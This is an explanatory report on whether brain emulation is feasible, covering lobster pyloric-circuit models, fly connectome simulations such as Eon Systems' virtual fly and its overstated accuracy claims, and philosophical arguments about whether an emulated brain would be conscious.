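Work on the same stomach cluster has helped to show how loosely wiring constrains the numbers in p. One of the cluster's circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit, each with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried every combination of five or six candidates for each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. All the versions had the same wiring, except that a strength of zero removed a synapse.

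They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of the cycle and of each burst.

| | Number of circuits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Within the lobsters' range on all 15 measures | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits in the last row had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the highest tested, but the seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Conversely, circuits with identical synapse strengths could produce quite different rhythms if their neurons differed.

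Nobody could therefore have worked out the rhythm from the wiring, since nearly 98 per cent of the versions failed to produce it. Nor could anyone work out the strengths of the synapses from the rhythm, because hundreds of thousands of combinations would produce it. Builders who only want a working stomach rhythm don't need one exact set of values. But the values have to work together, so filling each gap in the data with a plausible one would usually fail.

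Copying one particular lobster is harder. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing two circuits can reveal differences that don't show in their normal activity. A model could match the animal's normal rhythm exactly and still respond quite differently to a drug. Such a model would be a simulation of the circuit but not an emulation, by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

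All this evidence comes from models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. Some support comes from living cells. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the electrical properties of the same neuron differed severalfold from one animal to another. In another experiment, researchers used a computer to create artificial synapses between two living neurons, which then took turns firing. Changing either the strength of the synapses or one electrical current in a neuron greatly altered how quickly they alternated, although the wiring stayed the same. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) report experimental evidence in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* that synapses can make up for differences between neurons.

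Newer models give similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, from 2026, the model circuits had to match the real rhythm's timing closely, yet seven of their 15 adjustable parameters still varied over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, from 2025, reports that errors in the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than errors in how easily electric current passes through the neurons' membranes. If this is true of other circuits too, it is a problem for anyone relying on electron microscopes, which record little about the ion channels that carry those currents.

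### Memory after electrical silence

Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation completely. They first cool the body to about 20°C or below to protect the brain, and the brain's electrical activity largely or wholly stops. *Structural brain preservation*, a paper in favour of preserving brains for possible future revival, argues that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. They must therefore be stored in something that persists when the activity stops.

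The clinical studies are small but mostly agree with this. Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, interviewed 29 patients and people who knew them, and reported that the patients' abilities were fully preserved, though interviews might miss a subtle loss. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, compared 29 patients whose circulation was stopped with 33 whose wasn't. After surgery, 11 of the first group and 13 of the second had cognitive problems, including some with memory. So the operations did some harm, but stopping the circulation didn't noticeably add to it. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* does report that some studies link longer electrical silence to neurological problems afterwards,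 but a shortage of oxygen could explain this even if no memory depended on continuous activity.

The brain's electrical activity may not always stop completely when the circulation is stopped. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) report usable forehead recordings from nine patients. While the circulation was stopped, six showed no brain waves and three showed slow ones. Headphones also played the words apple, pear and banana during the operations. None of the 35 patients interviewed later remembered hearing them, but three named the right fruits when asked to pick some at random. Ross and colleagues suggest that these patients may have learnt the words without knowing it, but many people would name those fruits anyway. The study didn't test older memories, and it seems unlikely that a few slow waves could sustain a lifetime of them.

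Freezing is a more extreme test, because it stops nearly all of the brain's chemistry as well as its electrical activity. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which *C. elegans* worms still showed a learned behaviour after cryogenic storage and revival. One of the paper's authors carried out the experiment, and nobody has independently replicated it.

If lasting structure carries long-term memory, builders may not have to record what every neuron was doing at the moment of the scan. They could start x from a resting state, as the surgeons in effect do, and let the activity resume. The copy would probably lose whatever was in short-term memory, which seems to depend more on passing states. But the evidence doesn't show that memories are in the wiring, because cooling also leaves the proteins, receptors and synapse strengths in place, and any of these could hold part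 of a memory. Experimenters would have to change one of them and leave the others alone to learn which ones a scan has to capture.

### Losing experience with the wiring intact

A patient under a general anaesthetic usually has no experience until the drug wears off, though the neurons keep their connections throughout. *Everything and More* quotes the neuroscientists Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, who support mapping connectomes, as saying that drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, "probably without any modification to the connectome".

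Two brains can therefore have the same connectome while only one is having any experience. People who expect an emulation to be conscious can accept this, because they mean a running model in the right state, not a stored map.

Anaesthetics act on molecules that a wiring diagram omits, so a model made only from the wiring would contain nothing for them to act on. Given a simulated dose, a more detailed model might stop answering questions and show the same change in activity as a patient's brain. A close match would be good evidence that the builders had copied what matters to the drug's effects on activity and behaviour, but not that the model had felt anything before the dose.

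## Fly simulations built from a wiring diagram

The fruit fly is our nearest thing to a test of whether people can copy a brain without understanding it. Its brain is small enough to map neuron by neuron, yet a fly walks, grooms itself, finds food and remembers. Biologists can also engineer living flies so that light switches on one type of neuron, then compare a simulation's predictions with what the animal does. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with a deliberately simple model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain, gave every neuron the same rule, and simulated what would happen when the fly tasted sugar or felt dust on its antennae.

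### The same rule for every neuron

The model has 127,400 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which works a little like a leaking bucket that tips over when full. Incoming pulses raise its voltage, which drifts back down if nothing more arrives before it reaches the firing threshold. The rule uses two quantities for each neuron, its voltage v and its current input g:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

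Here V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how slowly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 ms and sets how fast the input fades. When a neuron fires, the g of every neuron it connects to changes 1.8 ms later by

w = ±0.275 mV × the number of synapses between the two

The sign is plus if the firing neuron excites others and minus if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues chose the sign using another group's predictions of which chemical each synapse releases. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

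Suppose a neuron at rest receives a pulse from an excitatory neighbour through 100 synapses. Its g jumps from 0 to 27.5 mV, so its voltage starts to rise at 27.5/20, or about 1.4 mV per millisecond. If the computer advances in steps of 0.1 ms, the first step takes v from −52 to −51.86 mV and g from 27.5 to 26.95 mV. After about 9 ms the voltage peaks near −47.7 mV, short of the −45 mV threshold, and falls back. But if another pulse arrives at the peak, the neuron reaches the threshold about 3 ms later and fires. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms.

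All these numbers except 0.275 mV came from earlier experiments and models of flies. Shiu and colleagues chose that value so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They adjusted nothing else in the model to fit feeding, and the model has no representation of food or hunger.

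### Sugar, water and dust

MN9's response to sugar was a weak test, because Shiu and colleagues had set the strength of the synapses to produce it. But the response does depend on the fly's particular wiring, since MN9 responded in every simulation that used the real connection strengths and in only 1 of the 100 that used randomly shuffled ones.

For a better test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies, and checked whether each type made the proboscis lift.

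| | Proboscis lifted in living flies | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most of these neurons don't lift the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more informative than the overall score, because 10 of the 11 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

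The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, though not enough to put a fly off very strong sugar. This was more surprising, because biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to slightly salty food, but living flies behaved as predicted. The model also identified six types of neuron that a fly should need to extend its proboscis to water. Silencing them in living flies showed that five were needed.

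The grooming circuit gave an independent test, because the researchers hadn't used it to set the strength of the synapses. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, the fly brushes them with its forelegs. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that helps to trigger this, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly excite this neuron, though we might expect both groups to excite it from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the signal from the other group, but the researchers had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

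Altogether they tested 164 predictions, and 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the 106 neuron types in the table, for which the right answer was usually "no", 84 per cent were correct.

Some of the failures have likely explanations. In the model, no neuron fires until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless another input is already exciting it. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model failed to identify the neuron Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed to show that the neuron Usnea matters for feeding. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides impaired feeding in much the same way as silencing the whole neuron. Usnea probably acts through these drifting chemicals, as many neurons do in the worm.

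These results support Sandberg and Bostrom's non-organicism, at least for a few simple behaviours. The modellers didn't need a theory of how the fly's brain produces feeding or grooming, but they needed to know about its parts. Glutamate, for example, can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false positives among the 106 types rose from 1 to 16 per cent. They knew to look more closely at Usnea only because experiments had already shown that it mattered. This fits Byrnes's worry that builders won't know what they have left out unless they know what the circuit is supposed to do.

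The fly tests were also easier than the one the worm model failed, which was to predict the strength of each response. Most of them checked only whether a neuron would respond or a movement would occur. Shiu and colleagues say that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Flies may also suit this method better than mammals do. In the blog post *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that the wiring is very similar from one fly to another and largely determines what a circuit does, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

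### Training the numbers that a map leaves out

Giving every neuron the same electrical properties is convenient but plainly wrong. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it on a visual task. Training helped to set the numbers that the wiring diagram doesn't provide. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the simulation accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli.

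This suggests that modellers can infer a good deal about activity from wiring when they combine it with other information. But training gives a model more freedom to fit whatever its builders want. Shiu and colleagues' model had one adjustable number, while a trained model of this general kind that they mention had 734. The builders also have to know what a circuit does before they can choose a training task for it. This is fairly easy for the parts of the brain that detect motion, but much harder for circuits whose purpose nobody knows, which are the ones people would most like to copy without understanding.

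### A body for the simulated brain

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean imaginary dust off its antennae, and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Two days later the company published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as a combination of existing models.

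| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, built from the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, also built from a connectome, with little effect so far on what the fly does |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
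| Links between brain and body | A few neurons, with the size of their effects chosen by hand |

Every 15 ms, the program works out how the simulated brain responds to the senses and passes the result to the body, which moves and changes what the senses detect. A living fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, but Eon reads only a handful. Activity in two types steers the fly left or right, another type sets its forward speed, and MN9 makes it start eating. The ready-made controllers then move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The connectome helps determine when the fly turns or stops, but it doesn't produce the leg movements that make the video lifelike.

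The company's announcements blurred this distinction. Andregg credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" based only on the wiring, the synapse counts, the signs and the simple neuron rule. The 91% comes from Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions, which were made with a model that had no body and were often only about which neurons would respond. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints a company statement that the same model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The original paper gives no such overall figure, and the 95% probably refers to the 101 correct predictions out of 106. Neither percentage measures how closely the virtual fly in the video behaves like a real one.

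The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon's method with projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. But machine learning also produced the controllers that move the virtual fly's legs. Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly isn't a full copy, and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

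Andregg acknowledged some limits, including that the model has no plasticity. Its connections never change, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories or get better at finding the banana with practice. It also largely lacks internal states such as hunger, whereas a living fly may respond quite differently to the same drop of sugar before and after a meal.

The virtual fly therefore falls well short of an emulation. It lacks several things that Zanichelli and colleagues require of even a minimal emulation, such as chemical modulation. It also performs only a handful of behaviours, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom require even a functional brain emulation to produce a broad range of basic activity. Eon says the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

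### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Realistic movement can also be poor evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this by connecting a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. Then they trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, until the movements matched recordings of real flies.

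The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network between the brain and the legs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked for that comparison. One also pointed out that worms' wriggling and flies' stepping are both rhythmic, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits.

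Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. The magazine says that Eon used the same kind of training as Brunton and colleagues, whereas Eon describes ready-made controllers and links chosen by hand. Turaga's doubt applies in either case, because controllers that can already produce walking don't need a fly's brain to do it. Eon could partly address this doubt by shuffling the connections and checking whether the fly still finds the banana and stops to groom. Shiu and colleagues ran a similar test for feeding, and MN9 almost always failed to respond. The evidence that the wiring matters is therefore stronger for extending the proboscis than for any leg movement in the video.

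### Flies that play video games

FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of our spinal cord. A newer connectome, MaleCNS, covers both. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it is the first complete map of the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint describing it, counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the journal Cell published the work on 3 September 2026.

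Greg Jefferis, who helped lead the project, told HHMI Janelia that the map "lets us get from eyes to legs in one go". Modellers could now try to replace the ready-made walking controllers with the fly's own circuits. They would still have to work out which muscle each motor neuron controls and what each sensory neuron detects. Brunton and colleagues say much of this work remains to be done.

Programmers were quicker to use the map to control video games. Within days, Alex Wormuth had connected a simulation of it to the shooting game Doom. His program converts the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for about 4,100 visual neurons, and converts the network's activity into commands to turn, advance or shoot. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a kind of punishment. Infobae reports that the character still wasn't surviving after thousands of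 rounds. The program allows some connections to change, but Moise (2026), in *Creierul unei musculițe a fost cartografiat*, notes that its documentation reports no evidence of learning. Jessica Paquette used the same map to control Mario in Super Mario 64, where he jumped about and kept running into a wall.

Leong (2026) wrote in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that such demonstrations validate the map's usefulness, because they show a mapped brain processing arbitrary signals and making functional decisions. Mineault disagrees. He enjoys the demonstrations but says that most of those whose code he could find don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that it had learnt a single track and couldn't cope with others, so it wasn't making much use of its visual input. Other programmers added a flexible trained network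 on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves. In those cases, Mineault says, "the connectome is beside the point". The digital sphinx has the same problem, since we would learn little about flies from a good score. We also learn little from the failure of Wormuth's program to survive, but for a different reason, which is that fly brains didn't evolve to fire a gun in response to pictures of a corridor.

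### Whether the virtual flies feel anything

Some people who saw these videos were uneasy, and one suggested that programmers were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". Andregg had written that nobody knows what Eon's fly experiences, and that his company takes seriously the possibility that it has experience.

Mineault points to details that the connectome leaves out as evidence that no one has uploaded a fly. These omissions would show that the simulation has no experience only if experience depends on at least one of the missing details, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether it does.

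Even so, his denial is easier to defend than Andregg's suggestion. Biological theories and integrated information theory both count against experience in a program on an ordinary computer. Functionalists have little reason to expect it in these programs, which reproduce only a small part of what a fly's brain does. Someone who thinks very simple organisation is enough for experience could still disagree, and it isn't settled whether living flies have experiences.

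The tests of the fly model can't settle whether it has a mind. Shiu and colleagues checked which neurons responded and whether the proboscis moved. None of their 164 predictions was about whether sugar tastes sweet to a fly, so the model could have got them all right without tasting anything.

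## Knowing whether a copy has a mind

A fly can't tell anyone whether sugar tastes sweet to it, but an emulation of a person could answer such a question. Suppose engineers emulate Bertha's brain, and the emulation remembers her wedding, makes her kind of joke, complains of a headache, and insists that it is conscious. Her family might well believe it. But people who already disagreed about whether emulations are conscious would have no reason to change their minds, because both sides expected a faithful copy of Bertha to say this.

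### The same report either way

Let C be the hypothesis that the emulation has experience, and R the observation that it says it does. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C once we have observed R:

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.6 for C. If we asked Bertha whether she was conscious, she would say yes 99 times out of 100, and once she would tell us not to be silly. A faithful copy would do the same whether or not it felt anything, so P(R | C) and P(R | not C) are both 0.99:

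P(C | R) = (0.99 × 0.6) / (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.6

The probability that the copy has a mind hasn't changed. Subtler questions about how red looks or how the headache throbs wouldn't change it either, because a faithful copy would also answer those as Bertha would.

A report of experience is useful evidence only if it would be less likely without the experience. When an anaesthetist asks a patient whether she is awake, a conscious patient might answer 95 times out of 100 and an unconscious one only once. An answer would then raise the probability that she is conscious from 0.6 to more than 0.99, because the drugs that remove experience also disrupt speech. A faithful copy of a brain would produce the same speech whether or not it had experience, so its reports would not be useful evidence that it did.

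The neuroscientist Shawn Mikula made the same point on the forum LessWrong, in a thread about his interview *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*. He wrote that if we ask an accurate simulation of a brain whether it is conscious, it will say yes, because we have assumed that it is accurate. He called it circular to treat that answer as evidence of consciousness.

### What a failed copy would tell us

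Real builders won't know beforehand that their copy is faithful, but what it says can be evidence of whether it is. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it includes everything that affects Bertha's behaviour. If it does, it will talk about experience as she does. If it doesn't, there is still a 10 per cent chance that it will. Suppose also that, whatever the copy says, we give it a 60 per cent chance of having experience if it is faithful and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't.

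| | Before the test | If it talks as Bertha would | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the copy is faithful | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Probability that it has experience | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The right answers raise the probability of experience from 0.40 to 0.56, but only by making it more likely that the copy is faithful. Passing more such tests can't raise the probability of experience above 0.6, the value we assigned for a copy known to be faithful.

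If the emulation fails to work like a brain, for example because it has endless seizures or never speaks, its builders have left out something the brain needs, but we can't conclude that it feels nothing. People who lose their speech after a stroke still have experiences.

A more interesting failure would be an emulation that does sums, recognises Bertha's sister and sorts apples by colour, but can't make sense of questions about what pain feels like. If adding a certain chemical to the model restored its ability to talk about pain, we would know that the chemical helps to cause what people say about their experience, and cautious builders would include it in every copy.

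In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, people debated whether such a failure would occur. One commenter expected that an emulation without consciousness would become much worse at writing philosophy papers about it. Another pointed out that some people with brain damage can't recognise what they have lost, even when shown convincing proof. He also suspected that a professor's upload that lacked consciousness could still produce papers that journals would accept.

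### Accepting other people

We never observe anyone else's experience, yet we don't usually doubt that other people have it. Someone who dismisses the emulation's reports may seem to have no better reason to believe Bertha's. Michael Cerullo takes roughly this view in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*. He admits that some doubt about uploads will always remain, but compares it to doubting that other people have minds or suspecting that we live in a computer simulation.

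This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof. But we have more reason to believe that Bertha is conscious than her saying so. Each of us knows that we are conscious, and she has the same sort of brain, which developed in the same way. Her emulation shares the organisation of her brain but not its material, so the comparison with ourselves is weaker, and how much weaker depends on whether the material matters. Someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness also has a particular reason to doubt the emulation, unlike a sceptic about other minds, who has no particular reason to doubt Bertha.

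Cerullo also argues that experience is the best explanation of what an upload would do. In his view, neuroscience has shown that consciousness serves to make information available throughout the brain and to support planning and control. We know from our own case that a system with these functions has experience, and an upload would have the same functions. He therefore concludes that uploads would be conscious. He puts our confidence in this conclusion about level with our confidence in many abstract scientific theories, though below our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow.

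However, our own case shows only that these functions come with experience in a living brain. Cerullo offers cochlear implants as further evidence, since they process sound digitally and don't turn people into zombies. He accepts that nobody has yet replaced a part of the brain essential to consciousness, but says we needn't wait because we already know that a functionally equivalent part won't change behaviour. That is true, but it also means that unchanged behaviour after such an operation would give us no new evidence about experience.

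### If experience causes the reports

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave a stronger argument for trusting an emulation, based on two checks. Each small part of the emulated synapses should behave like the biological part, as closely as anyone can measure, and the emulated person should say that nothing feels different. Engineers trying to build a machine that talked about consciousness might succeed by some trick. But if they only copied synapses, the commenter argued, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the emulation talked about consciousness as we do but for a different reason. The emulation's talk therefore probably has the same cause as ours, and if experience causes ours, the emulation probably has experience too.

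An opponent replied that the copy talks like a particular person because its builders meant it to function like that person's brain, so the match is no coincidence. He compared the copy to a dialysis machine, which cleans the blood without nephrons, the tiny units that do the filtering in a kidney. In the same way, experience might cause Bertha's reports while something else causes the emulation's. Another commenter answered that engineers design a dialysis machine to do the whole kidney's job, whereas a part-by-part copy of a kidney would fail if it left out a type of cell that did real work.

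Whether the argument succeeds depends on what experience is. If experience consists in neurons working together in a certain way, then copying the neurons and their connections copies the experience, and the argument succeeds. But if it consists in some chemical process inside each cell, the builders may have replaced that process with a formula for its effects. Each simulated neuron would then be like a small dialysis machine, producing the same effects without the original process, which would explain why the emulation talked as Bertha does.

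The argument is therefore good evidence against the idea that experience affects the brain in a way the builders failed to measure, because an emulation without that effect would talk differently. It isn't good evidence against Block's biological theory, because supporters of that theory can agree that experience causes our reports and need only add that a different mechanism could cause the same reports.

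The participants were unusually confident, but they didn't agree. One put the probability that emulations would be conscious at about 99 per cent, then raised it closer to 99.8 per cent while writing replies. Another wouldn't go much above 85 per cent on an empirical question he had no special knowledge of. The person who started the discussion thought emulations would probably be conscious, but worried that the truth might be a third option nobody had thought of. These are the opinions of a few people who chose to comment, so the numbers are weak evidence.

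### Looking inside

The neurologist Steven Novella thinks we should judge whether a machine is conscious by how it works. In *AI and the Chinese Room Argument* (2015), he says a sufficiently sophisticated chatbot could pass the Turing test without being conscious. He expects that more searching questions from trained philosophers would only start an arms race between testers and chatbots. He also rejects Searle's emphasis on biology. In his view, a conscious system needs parts with particular functions, such as monitoring itself, generating its own activity and telling a memory from a present experience. He says we will know we have succeeded when we can use our knowledge of how the brain produces consciousness to build a conscious computer.

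We could tell Bertha's emulation from Block's lookup table by looking inside, because the table has no self-monitoring or spontaneous activity. If the emulation is faithful, it has whatever self-monitoring and spontaneous activity her brain has, so it should meet Novella's conditions. But we don't know whether meeting them is enough for consciousness. Novella says that a computer made of wooden blocks moved by millions of workers could obviously never be conscious. Yet in principle the blocks could carry out the same self-monitoring as the emulation. He would have to either accept that the blocks could be conscious or say what else they lack.

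Mikula considers internal structure and is more pessimistic. He developed a method of staining a whole mouse brain so that researchers can trace its neurons with an electron microscope, so he knows well what a circuit map contains. In the 2015 interview *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, which led to the LessWrong thread, Nnadi and McKenzie asked him about uploading. He distinguished whether a circuit map is enough to simulate the mind accurately from whether such a simulation would be conscious. His answer to both was "probably 'no'".

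He doubts a simulation would be accurate because circuit maps don't show how proteins are distributed in the cells, or the small chemical changes that alter what proteins do, so a modeller would have to guess an enormous number of values. He accepts that realistic simulations are conceivable if they include enough molecular detail, but says it's unclear what detail they need, how to get it from an individual brain, and how to check the result.

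Even if the simulation were accurate, he would still doubt that it was conscious. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that consciousness is a pattern of neural activity. But he says a conventional computer still wouldn't reproduce the brain's causal structure, because its logic gates affect one another quite differently from the way neurons do. *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving and possibly reviving people, treats it as an open dispute whether the hardware must have the same causal interactions as the brain.

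On LessWrong, Mikula supported his view with the example of an animated picture. It records which of a brain's neurons fire in each millisecond of one second, with one pixel for each neuron. The resulting 1,000 frames, each about 333,000 pixels wide and high, play in an endless loop. The film reproduces the pattern of firing, but it would be absurd to call it conscious. Other participants replied that deleting a pixel from one frame wouldn't change the next, whereas silencing a neuron in a brain or an emulation can change what happens next. This is a good answer, much like Chalmers's reply about the clock. It shows that a recording isn't an emulation, but not that an emulation has experience.

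Another participant asked Mikula how he decides that anything is conscious. He said he looks for humanlike behaviour together with a living human brain or its equivalent. This test works for people, but to apply it to an emulation we would have to know what counts as equivalent. We also cannot find out which theory of consciousness is right by asking the emulation, because of the unfolding argument.

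### Joining a brain to a machine

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes testing chips inside a person whose consciousness nobody doubts. Surgeons would replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience, such as part of the visual system, with a chip and ask the patient whether anything has changed. If she says that part of the scene has disappeared, and engineers can't make a chip that restores it, this suggests that such chips can't support experience. If she notices nothing missing, this suggests that they can.

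The test has an advantage over interviewing an emulation, because most of the brain that produces the report is still alive. But if the chip sends the rest of the patient's brain the same signals as the neurons did, she will say that nothing has changed, whether or not she has lost some experience. Chalmers conceded this about the switch he imagined. If the chip sends different signals, she may report a loss, but the fault could lie in the chip's timing or chemistry rather than in silicon itself. Persistent failure would be more worrying, since it might mean that only living tissue can do what neurons do. That would support Cao's view that only a brain can have a brain's organisation. It would still leave open what a perfect replacement would feel, if one were possible.

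The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes testing whether a machine has experience by replacing half of a person's brain with it. Each hemisphere mainly processes the opposite half of what we see, and a bundle of fibres connects the two. After surgeons cut this bundle, patients often can't name an object shown on their left, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, but they can pick the object out with their left hand. In Watanabe's test, an artificial version of the bundle connects a living hemisphere to a mechanical one. If the subject sees a single scene that includes the half the machine processes, Watanabe concludes that the machine has experience, since the living hemisphere could not have produced that half by itself. Sceptics could check the result by taking the test themselves.

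Suppose the living left hemisphere does the talking and the machine processes the left side of the scene. If the subject says he sees a red cup on the left, the living hemisphere must have received a signal about the cup. The same signal would produce the same words whether the machine saw the cup or only calculated that it was there. An onlooker therefore learns nothing about the machine's experience from the subject's words.

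A sceptic who volunteers for the operation doesn't have to rely on anybody else's words, but he could still be mistaken about what he saw. If he really sees the whole scene, he has the experience in question. But if the machine contributed none of it, his living hemisphere would be in the same state, so it would form the same judgement and later the same memory. He might be convinced that he had seen the left side when he hadn't. If we find it incredible that a person could be so wrong about half of what he sees, we should accept the result. But Chalmers's fading qualia argument relies on the same premise, and we could have accepted that premise without an operation.

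Both tests could show whether a machine can take over from living tissue without disturbing the rest of the brain, which critics such as Cao seriously doubt. But they don't solve the problem of unchanged reports.

### The case for agnosticism

The philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that we should neither believe nor deny that AI could be conscious. He starts from the principle that we should believe only what the evidence supports. What we know about consciousness comes from human beings. He thinks this knowledge supports some conclusions about other organisms, but not even cautious ones about whether sophisticated AI is conscious, and he doesn't expect the evidence to improve soon. His view therefore conflicts with Lerchner's claim that we can rule out conscious programs without a theory of consciousness, and with Cerullo's confidence in uploads.

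McClelland is writing about AI, but the same reasoning applies to emulations. Every being we know to be conscious has a certain organisation and is made of living cells. One hypothesis is that the organisation is enough for experience, and another is that experience also needs living cells. Both fit everything we have observed in people, so those observations don't favour either. Bertha's emulation would be the first case to have the organisation without the living cells, and it would say the same thing whichever hypothesis was true.

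The best answer is that an emulation is much more like us than other AI systems are, because it is supposed to work as a human brain does. Many people think an octopus feels pain, even though its brain is organised very differently from ours. If we can be fairly confident about the octopus, it isn't obvious why we must withhold judgement about a copy with the same organisation as a human brain. Chalmers's replacement argument gives a further reason to think that the change of material makes no difference to whether the copy has a mind.

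McClelland could reply that octopuses, unlike emulations, have living neurons. We can't determine by observation whether that difference matters, but the arguments still have some value. Someone who finds the replacement argument fairly persuasive can give a faithful emulation a 0.6 probability of having experiences without claiming to know that it does. Whether McClelland would object depends on whether an argument from plausibility counts as evidence. If it does, the case for agnosticism is strong against Cerullo's claim that uploads "would be conscious" but weaker against a modest leaning either way.

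### What philosophers and neuroscientists believe

Experts disagree about these matters too. In 2020 the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 philosophers to give their views, and 1,785 of them, or 23 per cent, completed it. Most worked in English-speaking countries. The questions on consciousness and uploading went to a random sixth of the respondents, but the rest could choose to answer them, and about 1,000 people answered each.

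The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. People could choose more than one, so some rows add up to more than 100.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0, dualism 22.0, identity theory 13.3, panpsychism 7.5, eliminativism 4.5, other 22.7 |
| Mind uploading | Death 54.2, survival 27.5, other 18.4 |
| Teletransporter | Death 40.1, survival 35.2, other 24.8 |
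| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39.2, no 26.8 |
| Are some flies conscious? | Yes 34.5, no 38.4 |

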